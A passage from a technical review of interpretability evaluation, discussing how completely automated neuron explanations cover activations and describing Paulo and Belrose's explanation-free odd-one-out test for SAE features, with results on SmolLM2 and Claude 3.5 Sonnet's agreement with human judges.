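Together with the 89.8% pass rate on the input test, these results suggest that the Llama explanations usually name something that activates the neuron but often leave out many other things that do. This agrees with Transluce's warning that its scores mainly reflect the strongest activations. Precision is less certain, because neither study measured how often a neuron fails to activate on texts that fit its explanation.

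The omissions matter to anyone who uses the explanations to interpret a model's behavior. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* uses the explanations to classify neurons that are active on ethical questions, but its researchers did not check individual explanations on those questions. A neuron may be active on an ethical question for a reason its explanation does not mention.

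Liu and colleagues give each neuron several explanations, which could improve recall. But they scored the explanations by correlation, so it is unknown how much of a neuron's activity the explanations cover together.

### Judging units without explanations

The test itself may also be at fault. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different metrics can disagree about the same explanation, and that SAE features have no known correct explanations that could resolve the disagreement. One way to avoid relying on the explainer is to judge the unit directly.

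In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a person or a model five short texts, four of which activate the same SAE feature at a similar strength, and ask them to find the one that does not activate it. They mark the active tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the fifth, so that it is hard to find by counting marks. A feature counts as interpretable if people can recognize what the four texts have in common, even if they could not put it into words.

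On 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, the researchers themselves picked out the odd text 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weak ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with the human results at 0.84, so a model can stand in for people on this task. Scores that depend on a written explanation correlated less well with the human results, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. The features that people recognize most easily therefore do not always have the best-scoring explanations.

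Paulo and Belrose did not test neurons, but on their task a neuron that responds to ten unrelated subjects should score poorly, because its four texts would usually have nothing in common. A neuron that responds to a single subject that is hard to name could score well, so the task might distinguish these two kinds of neuron, which the simulation score cannot do.
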